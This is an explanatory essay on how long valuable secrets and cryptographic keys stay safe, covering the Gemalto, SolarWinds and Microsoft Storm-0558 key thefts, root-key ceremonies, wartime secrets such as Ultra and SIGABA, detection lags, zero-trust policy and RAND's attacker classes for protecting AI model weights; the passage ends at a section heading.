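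In February 2015 The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden. According to the documents, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto's network in 2010 and collected keys that were being sent to operators. One document mentioned 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia.

Gemalto replied six days later that the two agencies had probably carried out an operation. It said it had noticed sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 but had been unable to identify the attackers. It insisted that the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, because the company was by then sending keys to most operators through a secure system. It also said it had never supplied the Somali operator.

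The last point is specific and could well be right, since the agencies also targeted other manufacturers and the operators themselves. The rest is less convincing. Six days is a short time to investigate a five-year-old intrusion by two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and security researchers disputed the company's claim that stolen keys would have exposed only older, second-generation phone networks. Gemalto seems never to have recalled any cards, so there is no repair cost to report. No one outside the agencies knows how much they took.

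### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that the hidden access reached 18,000 organizations and that the attackers used it to install further malware at more than 200. In early 2021 the White House gave a lower count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature because the intruders altered the software before the company signed it.

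The intruders went on to steal signing keys from some victims. Many organizations ran their own login server, which issued tokens that Microsoft's cloud services accepted. Once the intruders controlled a victim's network, they copied the server's signing key and used it to forge tokens for any employee they chose. They could then read that employee's cloud email without the login server recording a sign-in. Each key worked for only one organization, so they had to repeat the theft at every target.

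Nevo put the period of undetected access at about 14 months, apparently counting from the first intrusion at SolarWinds in 2019. Customers began to receive the altered updates in March 2020, so they were exposed for about nine months. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign in December after noticing that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's logins.

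SolarWinds estimated its costs for the first quarter of 2021 at $18 million to $19 million. Its victims together probably spent much more, because each had to search its own network and replace its signing key. An organization that only removed the malicious software would have left the thieves with a working key.

### The Microsoft key of 2016

Microsoft built the login system for its consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, more than twenty years before the 2023 theft. Staff replaced its signing keys infrequently and by hand. The newer system for businesses and governments replaced its keys automatically, and Microsoft meant to bring the consumer system up to the same standard. It had planned to retire a 2016 consumer key in March 2021 but delayed. After the manual process caused a large cloud outage that year, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no alert to warn staff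 about the age of active keys.

A consumer key should still have given access only to consumer mailboxes. In 2018, Microsoft began to publish the public halves of its consumer and business keys in a shared list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Applications then had to check both that a signature was valid and that the type of key was allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft's standard code checked only the signature. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the developers of its business email switched to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the code made both checks.

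After that, the 2016 key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, the email service that many governments and large companies use. If the thieves took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, it became far more valuable after the theft.

Microsoft called the group that used the stolen key Storm-0558, and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. The Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts that studied major intrusions, judged that the group was affiliated with the Chinese government and was seeking intelligence. China denied involvement. From mid-May 2023 the group opened mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador Nicholas Burns in Beijing and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The group downloaded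 about 60,000 emails from the State Department in the weeks before Secretary of State Antony Blinken flew to Beijing.

The emails were unclassified, but China probably learned a good deal from them about what American officials wanted from the talks. The group could have opened far more accounts. Microsoft believes the group held back to avoid detection, which is plausible, though it may also have had only a few targets.

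### Who noticed, and how late

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. On June 15 its security staff saw unusual access to its mail, and the next day an alarm they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alarm used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. It had given false warnings before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft.

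Other victims had no such log. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that June 21 was when the group entered its mail, but later records put the date at June 6. Commerce could not check the date itself, because Microsoft had never collected the detailed log for customers without the license. Some victims mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon thought his looked fraudulent and learned of the breach only when the FBI contacted him a month later.

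Microsoft spent the first ten days assuming that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices. British investigators collected victims' phones on the same theory. On June 26 Microsoft realized that someone was signing tokens with a Microsoft key. In the Review Board's timeline, Microsoft had disabled the key two days earlier, and the Board does not explain the discrepancy.

The break-ins went undetected for about a month. It could have been somewhat longer, since Microsoft had based its starting date on logs that it normally kept for only 30 days. The theft of the key could have gone undetected for two years or longer.

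### How the key got out

Nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft listed 46 hypotheses and assigned teams to each one. The hypotheses included theft by an insider when Microsoft created the key and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft announced an explanation for the theft. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, and that the automatic record of the crash, known as a crash dump, had wrongly included the key. According to Microsoft, staff had moved the crash dump to the ordinary corporate network to study it, and Storm-0558 had found it through an engineer's account. Some evidence supports the part about the engineer. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company, in 2020, and gave one of Affirmed's engineers access to its network from a laptop that the group had apparently already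 compromised. Between April and August 2021 the group used this access to look for documents about Microsoft's login systems.

The rest of Microsoft's account was conjecture. The company soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis is still that a staff mistake let the key leave the secure system. In April 2025 it was still describing the routes it "suspect[s]" the group used.

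A company that does not know how it lost a key cannot be sure that it has fixed the weakness or that the thief took only one key. The Review Board considered it unresolved whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys.

### What the Review Board concluded

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It said Microsoft could have stopped the attack or made it much smaller by retiring the old key on time, checking which accounts a key was valid for, or looking for tokens that its own system had not issued.

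The Board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google records many of its login credentials in a database when it issues them, so it can refuse any it did not create. Amazon gives each user separate keys and uses them to make signatures that each work for only one action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair. These descriptions came from the companies, which compete with Microsoft, and the Board apparently did not test them. Google had also made its changes after the Aurora hackers stole from it. The main findings against Microsoft do not depend on the comparison, because they come from what Microsoft told the Board.

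The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of the Board's members in January 2025, and no public body has taken over investigating how the key got out.

### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, that would cost roughly $6 billion, about 90 times what EMC reported for RSA. But the initiative covers the security of the whole company, from staff laptops to unused accounts, and only a small part of the money can have gone to signing keys.

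The changes to the keys address most of the failures that the Review Board listed:

- In September 2024 Microsoft said that hardware modules now generate and store its login signing keys and that it replaces the keys automatically, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.
- It moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it. By late 2025 about 95 percent of the business signing machines had followed.
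- One standard library now validates more than 94 percent of the business tokens used inside Microsoft, which should make a mistake like the email developers' less likely.
- It has begun to check tokens against records and to limit what each key can sign, although it describes both only in general terms.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the number has not changed, about ten are further behind. These are the company's own figures. The Review Board had recommended that the government's cybersecurity agency check the large providers' practices every year and publish the results, but no such check seems to have appeared. Board member Robert Joyce wrote in April 2024 that he had seen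 "significant effort" by Microsoft (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old component of Microsoft's business login system would have let him impersonate any user, including administrators, in almost any organization without a stolen key. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his report and found no sign that anyone had used it. The episode suggests that the new protections for keys depend on the security of the old code around them.

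### Thefts since 2023

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR, the service behind the SolarWinds campaign, had read the email of some senior Microsoft staff. It later said the intruders had also reached source code and internal systems. The Review Board took this as further evidence that the company had not yet put security first.

In July 2025, hackers again targeted keys, this time by exploiting flaws in SharePoint, a document-sharing program that many organizations run on their own servers. They copied keys that those servers use to check data, which let them return even after the owner had installed Microsoft's fix. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and told customers to replace the keys as well as install the fix.

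That October F5, which makes equipment that directs and protects web traffic, announced that a state's hackers had long had access to its development systems. They had taken source code and notes on flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. Press reports blamed China. F5, which had known of the breach since August, found no evidence that the intruders had altered its products, but replaced its signing keys as a precaution. Stolen source code helps a thief find flaws but doesn't open accounts directly, and the owner can reduce its value by fixing the flaws first.

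### Keys that seem to have stayed safe

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI models, Miles Brundage writes that owners routinely protect keys whose theft would be worth billions of dollars, such as the root keys of certificate authorities. No one is publicly known to have copied a root key that its owner kept offline.

Authorities protect these keys mainly by using them rarely. A root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, which the authority uses for daily signing. The authority can store the root key in an offline hardware module locked in a safe. If someone steals an intermediate key, the authority revokes its certificate and uses the root key to certify a new one.

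The hardware module generates the key internally, and many models erase the key if someone opens the case. Several people with separate cards have to be present to bring a module into use, so bribing one of them is not enough.

ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, holds the most public of these ceremonies. It keeps the top key in the system that computers use to check that an internet address is genuine. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. At least three of the site's seven volunteer cardholders must attend. The participants follow a written script while cameras broadcast the event.

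This protection can cause delays. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open, and a locksmith drilled it. Changing the key takes even longer. ICANN created the next one in April 2024 and plans to begin signing with it on October 11, 2026, because computers around the world must first add it to the keys they trust. If someone stole the current key, ICANN could not replace it overnight.

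The safety record is also less certain than it looks, because a state that had copied a root key would use it rarely and quietly. A careful thief might have escaped notice before 2018, when Chrome began requiring new certificates to appear in public logs, which raised the risk of discovery. Spies may also have had little reason to steal a root key. To use a forged certificate, they must also divert the victim's traffic, whereas the Microsoft key opened mailboxes from anywhere.

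### What separates the two groups

| Secret | How often its owner used it | Where copies were | Age at theft or misuse | How misuse could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurID seeds | At every login | Fob, customer's server, RSA | Varied | Customers' own login records |
| DigiNotar's keys | For routine issuing | Hardware modules, apparently left active | Varied | Logs that the intruder could alter |
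| Microsoft's 2016 key | Constantly, until newer keys took over | Unknown | Up to seven years | No check for forged tokens |
| ICANN's first root key | About four times a year | Modules at two sites, with backups | No known theft in eight years of use | Public record of every use |

An old key is dangerous when its owner has lost track of where it has been. Microsoft could not rule out that a copy of its key had left its secure system, and by the time it looked, it no longer had the logs that might have shown whether one had. Age alone does not make a key dangerous. ICANN used its first key from 2010 to 2018, longer than the life of the Microsoft key, and many certificate authorities keep a root key for twenty years or more.

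How often a key is used matters more. A key that signs four times a year can stay in a safe, but a key that signs logins for a billion people has to be on a running system around the clock. Microsoft therefore could not have protected its login keys with offline signing ceremonies. It could only make the working keys expire quickly and keep them inside hardware, and the Review Board accepted that ordinary hardware modules may not be able to handle the largest services. The number of copies matters too. SecurID customers' servers needed the seeds, but one theft could be so large because RSA also kept them in a central file.

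Monitoring can still protect a system after a key is stolen, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Google's browser caught DigiNotar's false certificate because it had a list of the real keys, and the State Department's alarm caught Storm-0558 because it was set to flag programs that didn't normally open the department's mail.

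## Secrets that seem to have held, and thefts found decades late

Histories of espionage are mostly about thefts, because a discovered theft produces trials, inquiries and headlines. A secret that nobody stole leaves few records, and its owner may never admit that it existed. A list of famous cases makes security look worse than it is, while undiscovered thefts make it look better. The offline root keys of certificate authorities look safe today, but so did the US Navy's key lists in early 1984, when John Walker had been selling them for sixteen years.

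Nobody can say which error is larger, because both come from cases missing from the record. For each secret that appears to have held, one can still ask which rival it was kept from, for how long, and how anyone knows.

### The atomic bomb against Germany and Japan

General Groves aimed his security program mainly at Germany, and it seems to have worked there. In early 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders reported finding no Axis espionage, although the National Counterintelligence Center notes that they mentioned "suspicious indications". Their report is weak evidence that there was none, because the same security staff missed every spy at Los Alamos.

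Evidence from the German side is better, and *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reviews it. In 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. When the physicist Werner Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first insisted that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. A few days earlier Walter Gerlach, who had administered the German program, said that all the information it received about enemy work had been absurd. The recordings are limited evidence because some of the scientists may have suspected the microphones, and Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group, said almost nothing.

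The other evidence is a memo that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, sent to the White House in February 1945. German intelligence had asked by radio where the Americans made heavy water and how they coated uranium rods. It sent the questions to a station that it believed its own agent was running, but which the FBI controlled. By then the Americans were running huge reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that used graphite instead of heavy water. Whoever wrote the questions seems to have wanted help with a German reactor and to have known almost nothing about the American program.

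Germany was an easy rival to keep secrets from, so it was not a hard test of a security regime. Its scientists believed they were ahead and didn't check. Its spy networks were so compromised that the FBI was replying to their messages. Ord adds that Soviet scientists had openly published work on graphite and heavy water in reactors, and that the countries that most needed it seem to have missed it.

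Even this success may have included a small failure. In 1942 German intelligence sent Walter Koehler, a Dutchman, to New York to report on American atomic research. He surrendered to American officials on the way, and the FBI spent the rest of the war sending false reports in his name. Hoover boasted about the deception in 1946. According to the popular historian David Alan Johnson, the writer Ladislas Farago found Koehler's German file in the 1970s, and it listed more than twice as many messages as the FBI had sent. Koehler had apparently been sending his own reports as well, and if so, Hoover died without learning of it. The story rests largely on Farago and should be treated with caution, and Johnson found no record of American atomic technology reaching Germany.

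There is less evidence about Japan. Ord thinks that Japanese spying accomplished little, but he warns that information about it is hard to find.

### Ultra, which Germany missed and Moscow knew about

From 1940 the British regularly read messages that the German armed forces had enciphered on the Enigma machine, and they called the resulting intelligence Ultra. By early 1945 roughly 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, and its outstations, yet the British kept the secret from Germany until the end of the war.

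The evidence that Germany did not discover Ultra, the Allied intelligence from broken ciphers, during the war comes from German cryptologists. In July 1945 one of them, Erich Huettenhain, told his interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable if its operators followed instructions, though he allowed a slight chance that a vast set of punched-card machines might break it. The interview appears in Mucklow (2015), *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine*, a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA). Huettenhain had nothing to gain by pretending, since admitting that he had suspected the truth would have made him look better. The British public learned about Ultra only in 1974.

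The Soviet Union knew during the war that Britain was reading encrypted German messages. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypted messages to Moscow. He had already given Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research in September 1941. He confessed to British investigators in 1964.

Ultra stayed useful after the Soviet Union stole it because the Soviets were also fighting Germany. This was partly luck, since the Germans might have changed their ciphers if they had read a careless Soviet message about the source. Moscow also learned that an enemy could break rotor machines on a large scale, which was worth knowing after the war.

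### The SIGABA cipher machine

The American armed forces protected their most important messages with SIGABA, which the Navy called the ECM Mark II. Enigma's wheels turned in a regular pattern that codebreakers could exploit. SIGABA had five wheels that enciphered each letter and ten more that controlled which of those five moved afterward, so that one to four of them moved each time in an order that looked random. Mucklow calculates that an enemy who had captured the machine and all its wheels would still have faced about 2 × 10³² possible settings.

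He gives several reasons to believe that the Axis never broke it:

- A German signals intelligence unit recorded in March 1944 that it had begun to study American messages from an unknown machine. In September it stopped because the work was unprofitable.
- A Japanese attaché in Berlin reported that the Germans were getting poor results against American communications. The Americans were reading his messages.
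- Captured German codebreakers talked freely about other American ciphers that they had read, but none claimed any success against SIGABA.

The last point is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because the prisoners were proud of their work. It would be stronger if the Americans had always asked directly, but they were reluctant to press Luftwaffe cryptologists about SIGABA in case their questions revealed too much.

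NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) goes further and claims that no other machine system of the war remained completely unbroken. Mucklow's own evidence casts doubt on this, because the Germans also told their interrogators that they had not broken Typex, the main British machine.

All of this evidence concerns Germany and Japan, but American headquarters used SIGABA through the 1950s, when the rival was the Soviet Union. William Weisband, a linguist who worked after the war at Arlington Hall, where the Army produced its SIGABA keys, told Moscow that the Americans were reading Soviet ciphers. Nobody has shown that he had access to the keys, and the Soviet codebreakers' files remain closed. Crypto Museum's *SIGABA* more cautiously describes the machine as unbroken "as far as we know".

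Protecting SIGABA took a lot of labor. The United States would not show the machine even to its closest ally, so American crews ran it in closed rooms on British bases. Near the end of the war, the services suspected, wrongly as it turned out, that the enemy had got hold of one. General Eisenhower ordered new wheels, and workers made fifteen for each of the 10,060 machines. At the usual rate of fourteen a day, one person would have needed up to 10,800 working days to wire them.

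### The F-117 before 1988

Lockheed shaped and coated the F-117 attack aircraft to reflect very little radar energy. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and was ready for combat in 1983, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it or publish a photograph until November 1988.

The public knew that some kind of stealth aircraft existed. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, had announced in 1980 that the United States could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of a supposed stealth fighter, but it had smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels. The Air Force had therefore kept the shape and performance secret for about seven years.

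Secrecy made the aircraft harder to operate. Pilots flew only at night, from a remote base in Nevada, and went home at weekends. Two died in night crashes in 1986 and 1987, and fatigue may have contributed.

The main evidence that Moscow did not get the design is that no defector, trial or archive has shown that it did. The Soviets wanted stealth technology. In 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at another stealth contractor, Northrop, for trying to sell documents to agents posing as Soviet officers. In 1986 congressional investigators found that Lockheed could not account for hundreds of classified documents. Bad records may explain this, as they did for the missing disks at Los Alamos, but nobody can rule out theft.

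Lockheed's engineers had also built on Soviet research, predicting radar reflections using a theory that the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow in 1962. Soviet designers had the theory first but built no comparable aircraft, so a stolen F-117 drawing might not have helped them much either.

### The hydrogen bomb

Historians disagree about whether anyone stole the design of the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller first planned to use a fission bomb to heat one end of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let fusion spread through the rest. Calculations in 1950 showed that the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion produced it. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, in which radiation from the fission bomb compresses a separate capsule of fuel. The United States tested it in the Mike shot of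 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on the same principle three years later.

Klaus Fuchs last saw American work on the hydrogen bomb in 1946. For *The H-Bomb* (1990), Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret 1952 history by Hans Bethe, who led theory at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe wrote that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong", so by his account Fuchs's information could only have misled Moscow. Teller answered that Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on a design that already used radiation to compress fuel. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that Soviet archives contain Fuchs's very detailed account of this work.

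Both men had a stake in whether Fuchs had given Moscow a good start. If he had, the scientists who had resisted Teller's program, above all Oppenheimer, had wasted an American lead; otherwise, they had been right to doubt the program.

There are three other ways the secret could have reached Moscow:

- **Fallout.** Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Soviet scientists could have worked out from Mike's debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed. British scientists did learn this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. Carson Mark, Bethe's successor at Los Alamos, doubted that the Soviets could have done the same, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected snow after an American test, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain.
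- **A lost document.** In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper on the hydrogen bomb during an overnight train journey. The FBI never found it, and Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, thinks the case may never be solved.
- **An unknown spy.** In a 2008 book, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that an unidentified spy at Los Alamos had passed on the design. Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that historians found the evidence sketchy but worth investigating.

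The Soviets may also have worked out the two-stage design themselves. In August 1953 they tested the Sloika, or "layer cake", a bomb in which ordinary explosives compressed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Wellerstein and Geist reject the American experts' view that it was a dead end, partly because an early Soviet drawing of the two-stage bomb has a Sloika as its second stage. Designers with a fusion device that needed stronger compression had good reason to look for a better way to compress it. Soviet participants disagreed about who had the idea first, which fits a group discovery but could also fit a hint from outside.

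Independent invention, perhaps with some help from Fuchs's material, seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence does not settle it. Either way, the American lead lasted about three years. If no one stole the design, perfect security would not have extended the lead.

### How long thefts stay hidden

The cases above don't settle how much an owner should be reassured by not having found a theft. The table below shows the time between theft and discovery for six known thefts. The dates for the 1940s spies are approximate.

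| Theft | Began | Victim discovered it | Lag | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Hall, atomic bomb | 1944 | About 1950 | 6 years | Mid-1990s, after about 50 years |
| George Koval, atomic materials | 1944 | Mid-1950s | About 10 years | 2007, after 63 years |
| Oscar Seborer, atomic bomb | 1944 | About 1955 | About 11 years | 2019, after 75 years |
| John Walker, Navy keys | 1967 | 1984 | 17 years | 1985, after 18 years |
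| Robert Hanssen, FBI files | 1979 | 2000 | 21 years | 2001, after 22 years |
| Microsoft signing key | Probably 2021 | June 2023 | About 2 years | July 2023, after about 2 years |

Even the dates of discovery can be uncertain. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that project agents learned of the Los Alamos spying in late summer 1945. Wellerstein (2015) says in *Why spy?* that the spies went unnoticed for the first five years of the atomic age, which fits the dates of the confessions much better.

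None of the five human spies was caught within three years. Microsoft discovered its loss sooner, but only because the thieves used the key and a customer noticed. Outsiders can learn of a theft long after the victim does, as the last column shows. The FBI knew about Hall for more than forty years before the public did, so a lack of news reports is even weaker evidence of safety than a lack of internal alarms.

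For a secret that is two or three years old, hearing of no theft is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred. If *p* is the initial probability of a theft, and *q* is the chance that a theft would still be hidden by now, the probability after hearing nothing is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is 50 percent and five thefts in six stay hidden for three years, as in the table, the probability falls only to 45 percent.

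These six cases exaggerate the effect because they include some of the longest-hidden thefts on record. Herbig's figures on how long American spies lasted suggest a lower *q*, between 25 and 42 percent, which lowers the probability to between 20 and 30 percent. Her data leave out spies nobody has caught, so the true figure is probably higher. A theft may also have happened only last month, leaving the owner little time to notice.

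Good monitoring lowers *q*. If an owner records every use of a secret and checks the records, finding no sign of theft is stronger evidence that none occurred than it was for the Navy.

### What the successes had in common

| Secret | People with some access | How long it had to last | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | About 125,000 workers, most of whom knew little | About 3 years | Germany, with little interest and poor spies | Held |
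| Atomic bomb | The same | As long as possible | Soviet Union, as a high priority | Stolen |
| Ultra | About 9,000 at Bletchley Park | About 5 years | Germany, which trusted Enigma | Held |
| Ultra | The same | As long as possible | Soviet Union, with an agent inside | Stolen |
| SIGABA | Crews of up to 10,060 machines | About 20 years | Germany and Japan, which tried and gave up | Held; Soviet results unknown |
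| F-117 | Probably thousands | About 7 years | Soviet Union, which wanted stealth technology | Apparently held |
| Hydrogen bomb | Probably hundreds who knew the design | As long as possible | Soviet Union, as a high priority | Disputed |
| Navy keys | Many custodians | Years, for recorded messages | Soviet Union, with a volunteer | Stolen |

This small, hand-picked sample consists of secrets that became famous and that historians could later study, so it cannot show how often secrets hold. A Soviet file could also someday show that the F-117 or SIGABA secrets were stolen.

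The number of people with access does not predict very well whether a secret will hold. Ultra stayed secret from Germany even though thousands of people knew about it, while a single custodian was enough to expose the Navy's keys. A larger staff gives a rival more chances to find a willing insider, but the rival still has to be able to reach one.

The atomic bomb and Ultra are the most useful comparisons, because each program used the same staff and the same rules to keep its secret from both Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union got both secrets and Germany got neither. Soviet intelligence could draw on people in Britain and America who admired communism, and Ord notes that its recruiters had more success with appeals to the good of the world than with money. Few people with access to Allied secrets admired Nazi Germany, and many of the scientists had fled it.

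Duration probably mattered too. Groves needed surprise for three years, and the British needed Ultra until Germany surrendered. Secrets that had to last indefinitely against the Soviet Union did worse, but the Soviets also wanted them most, so the effect of duration is hard to separate from the effect of Soviet motivation. SIGABA lasted much longer, but its settings changed every day, so a thief would have had to keep stealing them, as Walker did with the Navy's keys.

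## Raising the attacker's cost or preventing theft outright

Like SIGABA's daily settings, much of modern network security is meant to limit what a single theft achieves. Security officials expect some intruders to get in, so they try to make every further step slow, expensive and easy to notice. This approach, called assumed breach, became American policy in 2021. For decades before that, organizations mainly tried to keep intruders out.

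### From keeping intruders out to expecting them

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the main ideas in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course. They borrowed the term "work factor" from analysts of physical security for the resources needed to get past a protection, which a designer should compare with the resources the attacker has. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. Someone typing guesses at a terminal might need weeks to try them all, while a computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second.

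Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that designers often cannot calculate what it would cost an attacker to defeat a protection. Attackers usually succeed indirectly, for example by finding a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. They also discussed protections that only reveal a theft, such as an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily break into the cabinet, but the next person who uses it will see the damage. They thought this approach seldom worked in computers because a clever intruder could erase the traces.

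Computer security experts knew that nobody could build a flawless system, but they still put most of their effort into keeping intruders out. The Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computers gave the top grade to systems whose designers had formally verified that the design enforced the access rules. Ordinary companies and agencies put a firewall between their network and the internet and largely trusted whoever was inside.

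That trust became hard to defend around 2010. Google disclosed the Aurora intrusion in January, and later that year William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, revealed that malicious code from a flash drive had spread to classified military networks in 2008. In December Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA division that protects national security networks, told a conference that there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more" and that the government had to assume that adversaries would get in. Fox News reported that Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, went further at the same event, saying an outside inspection had found no major computer system that an adversary had not penetrated. McConnell then worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a government consultancy, which gave him some reason to sound alarmed. Rash (2010) pointed out in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound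 First Step* that Plunkett's advice was not new to people who designed security in layers. It carried more weight because it came from the agency that guarded the most secret networks.

In 2011 engineers at Lockheed Martin published a way to act on this advice. They described an intrusion as a chain of seven steps, from researching the target to taking the data, and observed that a defender can stop the theft by breaking any one of them. Attackers also reuse tools and internet addresses, so if defenders record these after each attempt, the attackers have to replace them before trying again, which raises the cost of every later attempt.

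Governments adopted a version called zero trust, which GSA's *Zero Trust and Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* sums up as "never trust, always verify". Even an employee inside the building has to prove who they are to each application and sees only the data their job requires. An intruder who takes over that employee's computer therefore can't easily reach everything else. President Biden's Executive Order 14028, signed in May 2021 after the SolarWinds campaign, described a model that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred", as quoted in Illumio's *Operationalizing the Biden Administration's Cybersecurity Executive Order with Zero Trust*. OMB, the White House budget office, gave civilian agencies their instructions in its January 2022 *Federal Zero Trust Strategy*. The Trump administration amended the order in June 2025 but kept zero trust at its center, according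 to *Executive Order 14028*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

### Zero trust in 2026

Agencies had until the end of fiscal 2024 to meet OMB's goals, and most have not finished. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) reviewed the plans of 22 civilian agencies and found that only five had fully addressed the guidance GAO selected by August 2026. Agency officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. The headline of FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) overstates the finding, because GAO assessed the agencies' plans, not their defenses.

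A day after GAO published, Greg Bird of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said that 90 percent of the largest agencies had begun to implement zero trust by September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). This is more favorable than GAO's finding, but both can be right, since an agency can count as having begun after doing little. Bird also said that agencies now had to show that the new tools reduce risk, which suggests that they have not yet done so.

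The Pentagon plans to reach a target level of zero trust by the end of fiscal 2027 and an advanced level by fiscal 2032, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*. Less than eleven months before the first deadline, it was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its new identity system. The agency in charge calls that system "the critical first layer" (Mitchell 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*).

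### What an attack costs

Attacker cost is the money, people, time and risk of exposure that a thief must spend to succeed.

Money is often the easiest resource for a state to get. Su Bin's partners put the cost of the Boeing operation at about $400,000, and RAND, an American research institute, cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. Skilled people are harder to get, because a government can double a budget in a year but needs much longer to train someone to find new flaws in well-tested software.

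Such flaws are also scarce. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no time to fix. Every use risks revealing it, and once the maker issues a fix, the attacker gradually becomes unable to use it against every other target as well.

Time matters because the secret may lose value while the thief is still working, and a longer operation gives the victim more chances to notice. The risk from exposure varies most between attackers. John Walker died in prison and Su Bin spent years in custody, but Su's two partners stayed in China and were never tried. For hackers working from their own country, exposure mainly means losing their access and tools.

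### RAND's five classes of attacker

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation. It matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop that class.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
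| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading states, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The top two classes also have advantages not counted in their budgets, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Specialists in the top class are years ahead of published knowledge. The top budget of $1 billion is plausible, since a thousand people paid $200,000 a year would cost $600 million over three years, leaving $400 million for tools and infrastructure.

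The scale is crude in places. It puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups because stopping either takes a similar investment, although an insider may spend almost nothing. The top class has 100 times the budget of the class below it, so it is unclear how to grade an operation costing $100 million. RAND tells readers to adjust the classes to the attackers they expect.

### The attacker's break-even

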